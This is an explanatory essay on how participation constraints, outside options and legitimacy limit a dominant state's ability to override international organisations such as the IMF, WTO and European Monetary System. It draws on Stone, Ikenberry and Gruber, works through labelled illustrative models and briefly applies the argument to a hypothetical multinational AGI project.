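# How participation and legitimacy limit a dominant state's power to override shared institutions

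## The dominant state, the weaker members and the rules between them

International organisations are bodies that states create, usually by treaty, to handle business that no state manages well alone, such as lending to countries in financial crisis or settling trade disputes. Each has formal rules, the written procedures that set matters such as voting shares, vetoes and lending criteria. In many organisations one member, the dominant state, has by far the most power in the matter at hand. It can often get results that it could not have got under the formal rules. The weaker members are all the other states, from rich allies to poor borrowers.

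Weaker states join organisations whose rules a dominant state can bend, and they usually stay. The dominant state usually follows the rules, though it could bend them more often. A common explanation for both is that the dominant state needs the other states to take part, and they will do so only while membership serves them or while they accept the organisation's right to decide. Scholars disagree about how much this limits the dominant state.

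### Votes and loans at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has voting rules that let the United States block major policy decisions. The Fund began in 1945 with 30 members and now has 191. Votes follow quotas, which are members' core financial contributions and are roughly in line with the size of their economies. The United States has the largest share of the votes, 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing written for the US Congress. Major policy decisions need 85%, and all the other members together hold 83.51%.

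The 85% threshold mostly protects the institution's basic arrangements. The decisions that require it include changes in quotas, sales of the Fund's gold, new allocations of its reserve asset (special drawing rights), the expulsion of a member, and amendments to the founding treaty, which three-fifths of the members must also accept (IMF, 2016). The veto matters in practice because the quota increase that the members' governors approved in 2023 cannot take effect without American participation, which requires an act of Congress. In October 2026 the US Treasury was still working to get one, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

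Ordinary loans, by contrast, need only a majority of the votes cast, which is the default under the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, for any decision without a higher threshold. With 16.49% of the votes, the United States can neither approve nor block a loan alone, and needs the support of members with roughly another third. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) points to several studies suggesting that US allies tend to get more favourable programmes than other borrowers. Since US votes alone cannot produce that pattern, either other members vote with the United States or the main bargaining takes place before the vote.

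### Overrides and the choice to stay

An override occurs when the dominant state sets aside the result that the formal rules would have given. Overrides are hard to identify because nobody observes the result that did not happen. In spring 2025 Argentina, whose president was a close ally of Donald Trump, was running out of dollars, and the IMF agreed to lend it $20 billion at American urging, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. The urging was certainly influence, but it was an override only if the Executive Board, the 25 directors who approve loans, would have decided differently without it. The Board might have approved the loan anyway, because Argentina's shortage of dollars was real.

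Whether weaker members put up with overrides depends on their outside options, meaning what each could get without the organisation, alone or with other partners. For a government in a currency crisis, that might be a loan from a friendly neighbour or a rival lender, or it might be default. The participation constraint is the condition that membership, overrides included, is worth at least as much to a state as its outside option.

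Some invented numbers show how the constraint works. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a borrower in a normal year, an override reduces that year's value by 4, and the borrower's outside option is worth 7. The borrower stays as long as it expects overrides in no more than three years out of four, since 10 minus three-quarters of 4 is 7. If a rival lender raises the outside option to 9, the limit drops to one year in four, even though neither the dominant state nor the formal rules have changed.

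Exit means leaving the organisation, or moving one's business to a rival while remaining a member in name. To leave the IMF, a member need only send written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect the day the notice arrives. The members can change this right only unanimously. The departing state must still settle its accounts with the Fund, but a dissatisfied borrower stays mainly because it has no better alternative.

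The dominant state has a participation constraint too. Early in his second term, Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies, but not from the IMF. One reason to stay is that other members commit nearly six dollars for every American dollar in the Fund's main lending account, where American commitments make up 14.5% of the $1.3 trillion total. Washington can also lend by itself, as it did with $20 billion for Argentina in 2025, but then it has to provide all the money and bear all the risk.

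### Structural, formal and informal power

The political scientist Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, separates three kinds of power that a state can have over an organisation.

A state has structural power when it has an attractive outside option whose use would harm other states. The clearest example is in trade, where the United States can often exert more leverage in bilateral bargaining than through the World Trade Organization (WTO), as Stone observes in *Controlling Institutions*, his 2011 book on the IMF, the WTO and the European Union. If the United States bargained outside the WTO instead, the organisation would be less useful to the remaining members. A state can benefit from such an option without using it, and Stone thinks the skill lies in never having to. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was drawing on this kind of power when he told the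 IMF in October 2026 that it must speak up about distortive trade policies "or risk being sidelined". The American alternative is weaker in finance than in trade, however, because US law generally keeps the government from responding to foreign financial crises as quickly as the IMF can or with as many resources.

Formal power consists of the votes, vetoes and committee seats that an organisation's rules give a member. It determines what the organisation does in ordinary times. One example is the United States' ability to hold up the quota increase.

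Informal power is the ability to get results inside an organisation by going outside its normal channels, though doing so has drawbacks. A government might lobby the organisation's chief executive, or settle the agenda with a few friendly governments before the full membership meets. Important IMF loans have long followed conference calls among the deputy finance ministers of the G-7, a group of seven rich economies that includes the United States. Powerful states do well at this because they have better information and direct access to senior staff, and because other governments tend to defer to them when their own key interests are not at stake. Powerful states can also influence appointments informally. In 2026 the IMF reportedly dropped the economist Ricardo Reis from the running for chief economist after he criticised Trump's tariffs. If the report is right, the influence still had limits,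 because the job went to another critic of tariffs, whom observers thought less confrontational.

Stone argues that weaker members tolerate the dominant state's overrides because they get more formal power in return. A state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would do it severe harm, because everyone knows it could leave, while a state with a poor outside option can. The members therefore strike a bargain, which they seldom write down. The dominant state takes temporary control when its interests are intense, and the weaker members hold a larger share of formal power in ordinary times than their capabilities would earn them. American conduct at the IMF is consistent with this bargain. The United States has let its voting share fall below its share of the world economy so that new countries could join, while guarding its veto. But this also reduced its financial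 commitment, and saving money would explain the same choice.

The bargain depends on overrides being difficult, but not too difficult. If they were easy, the dominant state would use them routinely and the weaker members would have no reason to stay. But if they were too difficult, the dominant state might disengage, which would make cooperation less valuable to everyone else. Members determine how difficult overrides are partly through the design of the organisation. A WTO dispute panel has to justify its rulings by legal reasoning, which makes meddling difficult and visibly improper. The IMF's weak Executive Board and closed decision-making make meddling much easier.

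Not every informal practice fits this account. In the journal issue that Stone introduced, Mareike Kleine studied how governments pass European Union legislation and found that they gave way to governments facing serious trouble at home. She saw no sign that this deference depended on material power. Stone replies that her cases were routine, with low stakes for most participants, and that the eurozone bailouts, which involved critical German interests, might look different. If he is right, one can learn little about a dominant state's restraint from cases where it has little to lose.

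### Strategic restraint after 1945

Another explanation is that a dominant state follows rules because doing so benefits it over decades. In *After victory*, a 2001 study of the settlements that followed major wars, Ikenberry argues that powerful countries seek stable and cooperative relations, and that the kind of order they get depends on their ability to make commitments and restrain their power. A state that has just won a major war is at the height of its strength and can expect to lose some of it. If it practices strategic restraint by accepting limits while it is strong, it can win weaker states' consent to arrangements that may still serve it later.

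In his opening chapter, *The Problem of Order*, Ikenberry argues that the institutions the United States sponsored after 1945 locked other states into relations that suited Washington, but also put some restraint on Washington's own use of power. In his account, this restraint made the lock-in acceptable. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of the book, praises its account of restraint as a first step but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the WTO can bind a great power as Ikenberry's argument requires.

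That doubt also separates Ikenberry from Stone. For Ikenberry, the rules reassure weaker states because they restrain the dominant state. Stone assumes that the rules will not restrain it on the questions it cares about most, and that all members allow for this when they join. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The war is a problem for his argument because the United States acted without the backing of the United Nations Security Council when its power was close to its peak. For Stone, the war is a case of a dominant state openly using its structural power.

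### Two meanings of legitimacy

Writers on this subject use the word "legitimacy" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In Stone's theory it means voluntary participation, as the summary of *A theory of international organization* (2011), the theoretical chapter of his book, states. An arrangement is legitimate in this sense as long as every participant expects to gain from it, which is the same condition as the participation constraint. This definition has the advantage that researchers can model it mathematically without having to find out what governments or citizens think.

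Sociologists since Max Weber have usually used "legitimacy" differently, to mean the belief that an authority has the right to decide. People who hold this belief may comply with a decision that goes against them. A state can easily participate in an institution without this belief. For example, a government with no other lender may stay in the IMF while its ministers and voters regard the Fund as an American instrument.

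Outside his model, Stone himself uses "legitimacy" in something close to the second sense. He wrote in 2011 that the IMF had tilted so far towards American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. This claim would be hard to make sense of if legitimacy meant only continued membership, because the developing countries had not left. He also notes that the organisation may lose legitimacy among a borrower's own population when the United States intervenes on the borrower's behalf and extracts political concessions in return.

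A loss of belief in an institution's right to decide can have effects even if no member formally leaves. According to the Congressional Research Service, developing countries that see the international lenders as dominated by the West may be less likely to ask them for help or follow their advice. The dominant state's legitimacy cost is the trust, compliance or support it loses when others see it override an institution. From here on, "legitimacy" means the belief in a right to decide unless otherwise stated.

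### Do the limits bind?

The most optimistic view for weaker members is that the limits bind because members can leave. In Stone's theory, the main example, the value of exit limits how far the dominant state can go, and the limit tightens as the other members' alternatives improve. The theory can be tested, because it predicts that as American structural power declines, the United States will have to act with more restraint to keep organisations going, and formal rules will matter more. Where weaker members have no real alternative, the limit may be so loose that it never constrains the dominant state.

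A more pessimistic view holds that these limits are weak because exclusion is worse than membership on bad terms. Lloyd Gruber uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the ability of some states to proceed without others and so remove the status quo that the others preferred. A state may then join an organisation that leaves it worse off than before, because the status quo is no longer available. Its decision to join is voluntary only in a thin sense and is little evidence that it gained. Stone's definition of structural power already allows for this, because it includes options that harm other states when exercised. The disagreement is over how much the dominant state determines weaker members' outside options.

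The remaining possibility is that belief in the rules restrains power even where members cannot easily leave. A dominant state wants legitimacy from an organisation as well as participation. Stone observes that even the United States, with its global military reach, finds force cheaper and more effective when it acts with an international organisation, partly because the organisation lends the effort credibility and legitimacy. A captured organisation has less of both to lend. If this view is right, a visible override should lose the dominant state some legitimacy among foreign publics, officials or legislatures, even if no member leaves. Secrecy would then weaken the restraint, because an override that nobody notices does not reduce legitimacy.

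### A multinational AGI project

Proposals for several states to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, face the same problem as the IMF. If the United States took part, it would probably be the dominant state, since many of the leading AI companies are American. Its partners would have to judge whether formal votes and vetoes would protect them when the United States badly wanted a different result.

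The IMF is an imperfect guide to that judgment. It lends year after year, so a borrower harmed by one decision can borrow elsewhere before the next. An AGI project might produce a single result of overwhelming value, and a partner that quit afterwards would have little left to withhold. But the dominant state might need its partners' chips, energy, researchers or political support while the work was still going on, and a threat to leave during that period could influence its decisions.

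## Formal models of how far a dominant state can go

A formal model of an organisation represents its members as players with stated payoffs and predicts what each will do when it expects the others to pursue their own interests. Such models can show which conditions must all hold for a dominant state and weaker members to stay in the same organisation, and which changes would break it up. They cannot measure how many overrides a real government would tolerate.

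### Stone's argument

In Stone's bargain, weaker members tolerate occasional overrides in return for extra formal power. The bargain is needed because a dominant state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to follow the rules when it has strong interests at stake.

Two simpler designs would work poorly for the founders of an organisation. They would gain little from a rule that binds the dominant state at all times, because the state would break it just when it mattered. If they gave the state a permanent majority of the votes, it would also control the many decisions it cares little about. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book, Stone (2011) accordingly distinguishes formal rules, which generally protect the weak, from informal influence, which exists mainly to serve powerful states.

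No court decides whether the dominant state's interests are intense enough to justify an override, so something else has to deter the dominant state from overriding often. Stone thinks the deterrent is usually bad publicity. Judges make the deterrent strong, as at the WTO, and executives with wide discretion make it weak, as at the IMF. An assembly of states falls in between, because it deliberates in the open but a powerful state can still shape the agenda beforehand.

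The dominant state acts outside the organisation if working through it would mean giving up too much. Stone's example is the UN Security Council, which the United States marginalised when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and in Iraq.

If overrides are too easy, the dominant state uses them so often that it violates the weaker members' participation constraint, meaning that membership is no longer worthwhile for them. Giving these members more formal say helps to keep it worthwhile.

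Stone predicts from this argument that informal influence will be more common where power is more unequal and where the dominant state's interests vary more from case to case. His example is the European Union, whose governments handle security policy more informally than trade. As power spreads, more states can manipulate the agenda, so deep cooperation requires stricter and more open rules. On his reading, European integration stalled at a low level for years until the leading states accepted such rules in the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty.

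Stone predicts that a declining dominant state will have to show more restraint, but decline can also increase the temptation to use whatever influence remains. Stone saw striking evidence in 2011 that this had already happened at the IMF and the WTO.

### A worked example

The following example puts numbers on both limits. It is an invented illustration, far simpler than Stone's own model.

A weaker member gains B = 10 in a period when everyone follows the rules, and L = −10 in a period with an override. Outside the organisation it would get u = 4. If overrides occur in a share p of all periods, membership is worth (1 − p)B + pL on average, and the member stays as long as this is at least u. Solving for p gives the highest share of overrides it will accept:

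p = (B − u)/(B − L) = (10 − 4)/(10 + 10) = 30%

If ordinary periods become more valuable, the member tolerates more. Raising B to 12 lifts the limit to 8/22, or about 36%. A better outside option lowers the limit. With B back at 10, raising u from 4 to 6 cuts it to 20%.

The dominant state's gain from an override varies from period to period and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The state loses c each time it overrides, so it does so only when the gain exceeds c. The member will accept overrides in at most 30% of periods, so c must be at least 7.

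The dominant state must also want to stay. It gets 5 per period by following the rules, plus its net gain from overrides. It overrides in a share (10 − c)/10 of periods and gains a net (10 − c)/2 on average when it does, so overrides add (10 − c)²/20 per period on average.

| Cost of an override, c | Share of periods with an override | Average value to the weaker member | Average value to the dominant state |
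|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2 | 5.80 |
| 7 | 30% | 4 | 5.45 |
| 8 | 20% | 6 | 5.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 8 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 5.00 |

Suppose the dominant state could get 5.2 outside the organisation. It stays only if the cost c is at most 8, so the organisation can exist with any c between 7 and 8. Within that range, the dominant state prefers a lower c and the weaker member prefers a higher one. At 8, the weaker member gets 6, well above its outside option, and the dominant state is indifferent between staying and leaving. At 7, the weaker member is indifferent.

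With a better outside option of 5.8, the dominant state stays only if c is at most 6, but the weaker member still needs c to be at least 7. No value of c keeps both in, so no organisation is possible. The breaking point is an outside value of 5.45, less than 5% above 5.2. In this example, a small improvement in the dominant state's alternatives can end an arrangement that looked stable, even though nobody has behaved worse than before.

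In the same example, a dominant state might benefit from giving away formal power. If the outside option is again 5.2 and a larger formal voice raises the weaker member's B from 10 to 12, the member now tolerates overrides in 36% of periods. That allows c to fall from 7 to about 6.4, which raises the dominant state's maximum payoff from 5.45 to about 5.66. The dominant state gains overall if its loss from granting the extra voice is less than about 0.21 per period. This is a simple version of Stone's bargain, in which the dominant state accepts less in ordinary periods in exchange for more freedom in the periods that matter to it.

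### When the only penalty lies in the future

In the example, a dominant state loses something as soon as it overrides the institution. Often most of the loss comes later, when other states stop cooperating. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to earlier moves.

Let V be how much more the state gets from each future period if cooperation continues than if it ends. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the state puts on the next period relative to the present one. If one violation ends cooperation for good, the violator loses dV + d²V + d³V + ... = dV/(1 − d). The state follows the rules if the one-time gain from breaking them is smaller than this sum.

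With d = 0.9 and V = 5, the sum is 9 times 5, or 45. The state would then resist a temptation worth eight ordinary periods of cooperation, but not one worth ten. With d = 0.5, the sum is only 5. The weight d reflects patience, but it also falls when a government may soon lose office, when the organisation may not last, or when it rarely makes decisions.

The condition also makes Stone's point about promises precise. Under rules that everyone always followed, the weaker member in the example would get 10 inside and 4 outside, so its V is 6. At d = 0.9 it would give up any one-time gain below 54. The dominant state would get 5 inside and 5.2 outside, so its V is negative, and a threat to end cooperation could not deter it from taking even a small one-time gain. This difference does not require the dominant state to be less honest or less patient, because both states have the same d.

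Ending cooperation also hurts the states that impose it as punishment. After a violation, everyone who values the organisation would be better off forgiving it and continuing to cooperate, and a dominant state that expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the restraint the threat could produce.

### Voting without anyone to enforce the result

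In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) used a condition of this kind to explain why so many organisations require unanimity. In their model, countries vote on joint actions that work only if all of them take part, such as a common tariff on imports from outside a customs union. Every country gets the same benefit, but each has either a low or a high cost that only it knows. No outside authority can force countries that lose a vote to take part.

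In their example, two countries each gain 1 from the action and bear a cost of either 0.5 or 1.2. If their costs differ, acting leaves the low-cost country with 0.5 and the high-cost country with −0.2. The total is positive, so before they know their costs, both would want a rule under which they act whenever either is in favour. But the high-cost country can save 0.2 by not taking part. If both costs are equally likely and independent, following the rule is worth an average of 0.2 per period to each country, and the repeated-game condition holds only if d is at least one half. Less patient countries have to settle for unanimity, which is worth only 0.125 per period but needs no enforcement.

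In the general case too, the best voting rule is some kind of majority above a critical value of d and unanimity below it. A higher majority threshold does not help impatient countries, because an outvoted country is just as tempted to defect under a three-quarters rule as under a two-thirds rule. The temptation disappears only when no country can be outvoted. Maggi and Morelli also find that when some issues have higher stakes than others, there is a range of d in which members should decide the high-stakes issues by unanimity and the rest by majority. The European Union does roughly this by requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

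The model assumes that members are alike in advance, which rules out a dominant state, but it also compares rules that treat members equally with a dictatorial rule that lets one country decide everything. Under some conditions the other countries would still join, because even the dictator's choices leave them better off on average. But they gain less from the organisation, so they have a stronger reason to ignore a decision that hurts them. A dominant state can therefore push its advantage so far that weaker members stay but stop complying, a limit that the participation constraint alone does not capture.

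*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) uses a later model of the same type to specify the rules in more detail. It finds that the best stable arrangement for a collective decision amounts to a set of voting weights, and studies how that arrangement changes with the members' patience.

### How staff can favour a dominant state without orders

Stone's dominant state intervenes when it wants something, but *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, April 2026) shows how a dominant state could get much of what it wants without intervening. The paper models a development lender such as the World Bank, and the crucial player is the lender's staff, called the agency.

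The model is meant to explain why countries like Germany contribute money to the World Bank without expecting loans. Germany has only about 4% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, against about 16% for the United States, and it could spend the same money on development by itself. Malis and colleagues suggest that Germany benefits from other countries' money, especially American money, and from the staff's skill at finding good projects.

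In the main version of the model, the dominant state cares only about a project's political value to itself. The other members care about a project's value for development, along with some private interests. The agency wants as many projects approved as possible, regardless of their quality. Malis and colleagues chose this assumption about the agency to see whether it would behave as if it cared about development and politics even when it cared about neither. They do not claim that real staff are so cynical.

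A round of the game begins when a possible project comes up. Everyone knows its political value, but each player has only a private estimate of its development value. The agency then decides whether to recommend the project. If it does, it publishes its estimate, and the dominant state and the members each support or oppose the project. The project goes ahead if its supporters have at least half of the weighted votes. Boards of this kind rarely hold formal votes, but the model still applies to them. At the IMF, for example, the chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters would have enough votes to win.

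Preparing a recommendation takes work, and rejection damages the agency's reputation, so the agency recommends a project only if approval is likely enough. Suppose that preparation lowers the agency's payoff by 1, approval raises it by 5 and rejection lowers it by a further 3. The agency then recommends a project only if the chance of approval is at least one half.

A project's chance of approval depends on whether the dominant state supports it. If that state has 16% of the votes, a project it supports needs about 40% of the other members' votes, while one it opposes needs about 60%. Even if nobody pressures its staff, the agency therefore requires a lower estimated development value for projects the dominant state likes than for those it dislikes.

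As a result, the approved projects that the dominant state supports are, on average, worse for development than the approved projects it opposes, even though it has no preference for bad projects. This is because a project it opposes has to meet a higher standard to be approved. The poor performance of politically favoured loans is therefore not enough to show that politics damaged any particular loan.

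### Limits on votes and on expertise

The gap between the two thresholds widens as the dominant state's vote share rises. If it holds a third of the votes, a project it likes needs only about a quarter of the other members' votes, while a project it dislikes needs about three-quarters. As its share approaches one half, its vote alone comes to decide whether a project passes. The agency then has no reason to screen projects for development value. The members would be paying for projects the dominant state liked, which on average would be no better for development than projects picked at random.

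Malis and colleagues assume that an average unscreened project is worth less to the members than their outside option, because otherwise they would not need the staff's advice. Members would therefore not join an organisation in which the dominant state's share came close to one half. Harry Dexter White, the American negotiator who helped design the IMF, likewise doubted that many countries would join a powerful organisation if one or two members could control its policies. The United States provided about 60% of the Fund's original money but accepted about 30% of the votes.

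The members want the dominant state to have more than the smallest possible share of the votes. When staff know little about projects, they hold back recommendations for fear of rejection. A dominant state with a sizeable block of votes makes some approvals more certain, so staff recommend more projects and the members have more to choose from. With numbers chosen to resemble the late 1940s, one plausible bargain in the model is for the dominant state to pay 90% of the costs in return for a third of the votes.

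Expertise has an upper limit for a different reason. As the agency's estimates become more accurate, the members rely on them more, so a good project can pass without the dominant state's support. The two thresholds move together. With perfect information and only small private interests among the members, the agency recommends every project whose development value exceeds its cost to the members and ignores the dominant state's wishes. Extra votes are then worth little to the dominant state, which still has to pay its share.

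Whether the dominant state stays depends on how often it likes what the agency recommends. Suppose that a project is worth 5 to the state if it helps a friend and −5 if it helps a rival, and that each approved project costs the state 0.5. If 60% of projects help friends, the state gains an average of 0.5 per approved project and may stay. If only half do, the political gains and losses cancel, and it loses an average of 0.5 per project. Malis and colleagues conclude that a dominant state would never join a perfectly expert organisation if it disliked at least half of the projects. They think that much disagreement is likely in a world divided between two blocs.

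Too little expertise also breaks up the organisation, because members then get only what they could get alone. The staff must know enough to be useful to the members, but not so much that they can do without the dominant state. Modest improvements in expertise can benefit everyone, since more confident staff propose more projects of every kind, including some that the dominant state wants. Beyond a certain point, more expertise benefits the members at the dominant state's expense.

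In this model, giving an organisation strong technical staff restrains a dominant state but can also cause it to leave. Malis and colleagues assume that the state cares only about politics, which makes this conflict especially sharp. They acknowledge that the conflict would disappear if the state cared enough about development.

### Two models for two kinds of decision

In Stone's formal model, as Malis and colleagues describe it, every player has complete information, the staff make no strategic choices, and the dominant state can veto a decision after the others have made it. Malis and colleagues think this model fits the major IMF decisions that the United States can veto, while their own fits ordinary loans, which the United States cannot block alone.

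American defeats on ordinary loans support their assumption. According to a State Department report, the United States voted against 10 and abstained on 17 of the more than 500 loans that the international lenders had considered since January 1977, and all 27 were approved. Between 1992 and 1996, the United States opposed more than 100 development bank loans on environmental grounds, and the boards nearly always approved them. But a losing vote does not show how hard Washington tried to win, and a government may vote no mainly to satisfy its own legislature.

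The models also differ on how influence works. Stone's dominant state gets exceptions by going outside normal channels, and it loses some legitimacy each time. Stone tested that idea on the IMF's lending records in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*. In the model of Malis and colleagues, the dominant state's formal votes influence the staff before any meeting. Strictly speaking, no override occurs, because the formal rules produce the outcome. Newspapers then have no incident to report, so there may be no loss of legitimacy either.

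If influence works as Stone describes, members can limit it by making decisions more open, because overrides would then attract more bad publicity. Openness would do much less in the second model, where staff have already adjusted their recommendations and everyone knows about the bias and tolerates it. Members would then have to reduce the dominant state's votes or improve the staff's expertise. Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same organisation, with staff anticipating American wishes on routine loans and American officials intervening directly in a crisis.

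Despite these differences, in both models a dominant state can have too little influence as well as too much. In Stone's model the members have to keep the cost of an override within a range, and in the other model they have to keep the vote share and the staff's expertise within ranges. Suitable ranges may not exist. As other countries grew richer after the war, they could pay more and wanted more votes in return. Meanwhile, better staff reduced what the dominant state gained from its own votes, so it had a reason to demand more votes too. Malis and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot satisfy both demands.

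### Does the argument need a superpower?

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, argues that Stone's account captures American ambivalence towards treaties well, but treats informal conduct as opportunism by a superpower and does not extend to states of comparable strength. It also covers the mix of formal and informal methods inside one organisation, but not the earlier choice between a binding treaty and a loose understanding.

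Verdier's own model has two countries of similar power that cooperate without a binding agreement. Some countries would cooperate in any case, but others are tempted to cheat, and a partner cannot tell in advance which kind it faces. Treaties help because a government that spends time and political effort on ratification shows that it is serious. Informal agreements are attractive because they avoid that effort, but this also means they cannot give the same signal.

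In his solution, every country has an outside option. A country that can switch partners whenever its current one cheats can't be exploited for long, and even countries mildly tempted to cheat can cooperate informally. He argues that great powers had such alternatives when alliances were loose, as in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and after the Cold War, and that they used informal security arrangements more freely then than in times of rigid blocs.

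Outside options thus have opposite effects in the two accounts. In Stone's account, one state's promises are unreliable because it has a much better alternative than the rest, while in Verdier's, all the states have alternatives that protect them from unreliable partners. The accounts are compatible, since the first depends on how unequal the options are and the second on how widely available they are. Stone also uses "informal" to mean departures from an organisation's written rules, whereas Verdier uses it to mean agreements that were never binding.

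Verdier's objection limits how far Stone's argument reaches. Stone himself observes that in the European Union, which has no single dominant member, a few major states share informal influence and negotiate over it. In an organisation with two or three strong members, an override by one might provoke another into resisting, a restraint that the worked example above leaves out. But where one state is far ahead of the rest, the objection does not undermine Stone's argument about promises.

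### What the models cannot show

A limit can follow from a model's assumptions, but whether it affects a real government depends on quantities that nobody observes directly. In the worked example, the member accepts overrides in up to 30% of periods if its outside option is worth 4 and up to 20% if it is worth 6. No finance ministry could estimate the value of IMF membership that precisely. If the dominant state overrides the rules in only 5% of periods, the limit does not affect its behaviour at either value.

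A good fit with history does not show which model is right. The falling American share of IMF votes is consistent with Stone's bargain, but also with the United States simply wanting to save money. Malis and colleagues add a third explanation, that members became richer, the staff improved and, after the Cold War, the United States became less interested in political projects. Researchers need cases where these explanations predict different outcomes to tell them apart.

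The models also simplify how states decide to leave. In the worked example, a single member stands for all the weaker ones, and Malis and colleagues likewise treat the members as accepting or rejecting the organisation together. Real governments leave one at a time. One small borrower's departure may do the dominant state almost no harm, and fifty governments that could make a powerful threat together may never do so. Malis and colleagues also leave out vote trading and treat each project as a separate game, so their members cannot punish a dominant state in a later project for what it did in an earlier one.

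Another difficulty is that the member in the example knows how often overrides occur, while a real government often does not. It may stay because it underestimates how often the rules have failed to protect it, or leave in anger over a decision that would have gone against it even if the rules had been followed.

None of these models includes legitimacy as a belief, except perhaps as part of the cost c. They show what follows if publics and officials punish a visible override. Experiments and surveys are needed to find out whether people do so, and how severely.

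All the calculations above treat the weaker members' outside options as fixed. If the dominant state can make life outside the institution worse, it can override the institution more often before members leave. In the worked example, cutting u from 4 to 0 raises the tolerable share of overrides from 30% to 50%, and at −10 the member would stay however often the dominant state broke the rules.

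## Why weaker states join when staying out is worse

When a government joins an organisation, it shows only that it prefers membership to the alternatives available at the time. Gruber based his account of go-it-alone power on this point in his 2000 book *Ruling the World*. According to Cafruny (2001), whose review has the same title as the book, Gruber was challenging the assumption, common to the main schools of international relations theory, that cooperation benefits every state that signs up to it.

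Suppose two states with economies too large for others to ignore agree on common trade rules and put them into effect between themselves. A smaller neighbour that preferred the old arrangement cannot go back to it, because that arrangement depended on the two large economies. It can only join the new one or stay outside while trade and investment shift towards the members. If joining is less bad, the neighbour joins, even though nobody has threatened it. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, a 2005 critique of theories that treat institutions as voluntary bargains, calls this idea simple and correct.

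The worked example from the formal models shows how much freedom this gives a dominant state. In that example, a period was worth 10 to the weaker member without an override and −10 with one, and its outside option was worth 4, so it accepted overrides in at most 30% of periods. Suppose that 4 was the value of the old status quo, and that the new organisation's mere existence reduces the value of staying out to −5. By the same participation formula, the member now accepts overrides in up to 75% of periods.

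| Share of periods with an override | Value of membership | Compared with the old status quo (4) | Compared with exclusion (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 2 better | 11 better |
| 30% | 4 | equal | 9 better |
| 50% | 0 | 4 worse | 5 better |
| 75% | −5 | 9 worse | equal |
| 90% | −8 | 12 worse | 3 worse |

Between 30% and 75%, the member chooses to stay even though it is worse off than if the organisation had never existed. If exclusion is worth −10, the limit disappears.

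With exclusion worth −5, the lowest override cost that keeps the weaker member in falls from 7 to 2.5, which raises the dominant state's maximum payoff from 5.45 per period to about 7.8. This lower minimum can also make a new organisation possible. If the dominant state could get 5.8 on its own, which previously ruled out any organisation, an override cost between 2.5 and 6 now keeps both sides in.

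### Mexico and the North American Free Trade Agreement

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico came into force in 1994. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement. Nobody coerced them into it, he argues, but they joined because they feared their neighbours would go ahead without them. He thinks the same fear explains much of the developing world's turn to free trade in those years.

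Moe describes the case a little differently, with Canada and the United States as prime movers and only Mexico as a reluctant joiner. This is probably because there were two agreements. The United States and Canada had a free trade agreement from 1989, which put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage. Once the United States began talks with Mexico, Canada risked losing its special access. If this explanation is right, a state can help replace one status quo and later lose the arrangement that replaced it.

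*The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry into NAFTA* argues instead that NAFTA was most important as a commitment device, a way for a government to make its own policies hard to reverse. The Mexican government had already privatised state firms, deregulated and opened the country to foreign investors. Manufacturing had little protection left. In the treaty, Mexico promised to end protection in agriculture and services within 15 years in return for lower American and Canadian barriers and less uncertainty about trade disputes.

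Mexico may have joined NAFTA to lock in its economic reforms, or because it feared exclusion from an agreement between the United States and Canada. If those two countries had never signed anything, Mexico would still have wanted a treaty with the United States, its largest trading partner, under the first explanation, but would have been content without one under the second. Mexico's reforms before NAFTA favour the first explanation but don't prove it, since a government may also open its economy because it sees others doing so.

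Part of the disagreement may be about whose gains to count. A reforming president can benefit from a treaty that binds later presidents, while farmers who lose their trade protection do not. This could be true of Mexico, in which case "Mexico joined voluntarily" would describe only its government's choice.

### The European Monetary System

European governments set up the European Monetary System in March 1979 to steady the exchange rates between their currencies. Its core, the exchange-rate mechanism, required each member to keep its currency close to agreed rates. Gruber (2004) uses the system as his main European case in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, because the system's architects could deny everyone else the option of keeping the status quo. As Moe reports the argument, the architects were Germany and France, and Italy and Britain joined once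 the system existed, although they would have preferred no system at all.

The terms were hard on countries with weak currencies. When Italian prices rose faster than German ones, Italy could normally let the lira fall to keep its exports competitive. Under fixed rates it would have to bring inflation down instead, usually by cutting spending and tightening credit. *Creating Stability* (Aspinwall, 2000) describes how the weak-currency governments tried to make Germany share this burden. German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had also hoped for a more equal system, but the German central bank and other domestic groups would not accept one. The final compromise obliged weak-currency countries to act when their currencies reached the limit, but only presumed that strong-currency countries would do so. Italy also asked for larger payments to poorer regions but did not get them.

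The evidence so far fits Gruber's argument, but Aspinwall's comparison of Britain, France and Italy challenges the claim that exclusion left states no real choice. The three economies were of similar size, all had high inflation, and all three governments knew that the burden of adjustment would fall on them. France and Italy joined the exchange-rate mechanism at the start, while Britain stayed out until 1990. If exclusion had been harmful enough to leave no real choice, Britain should have felt that harm too.

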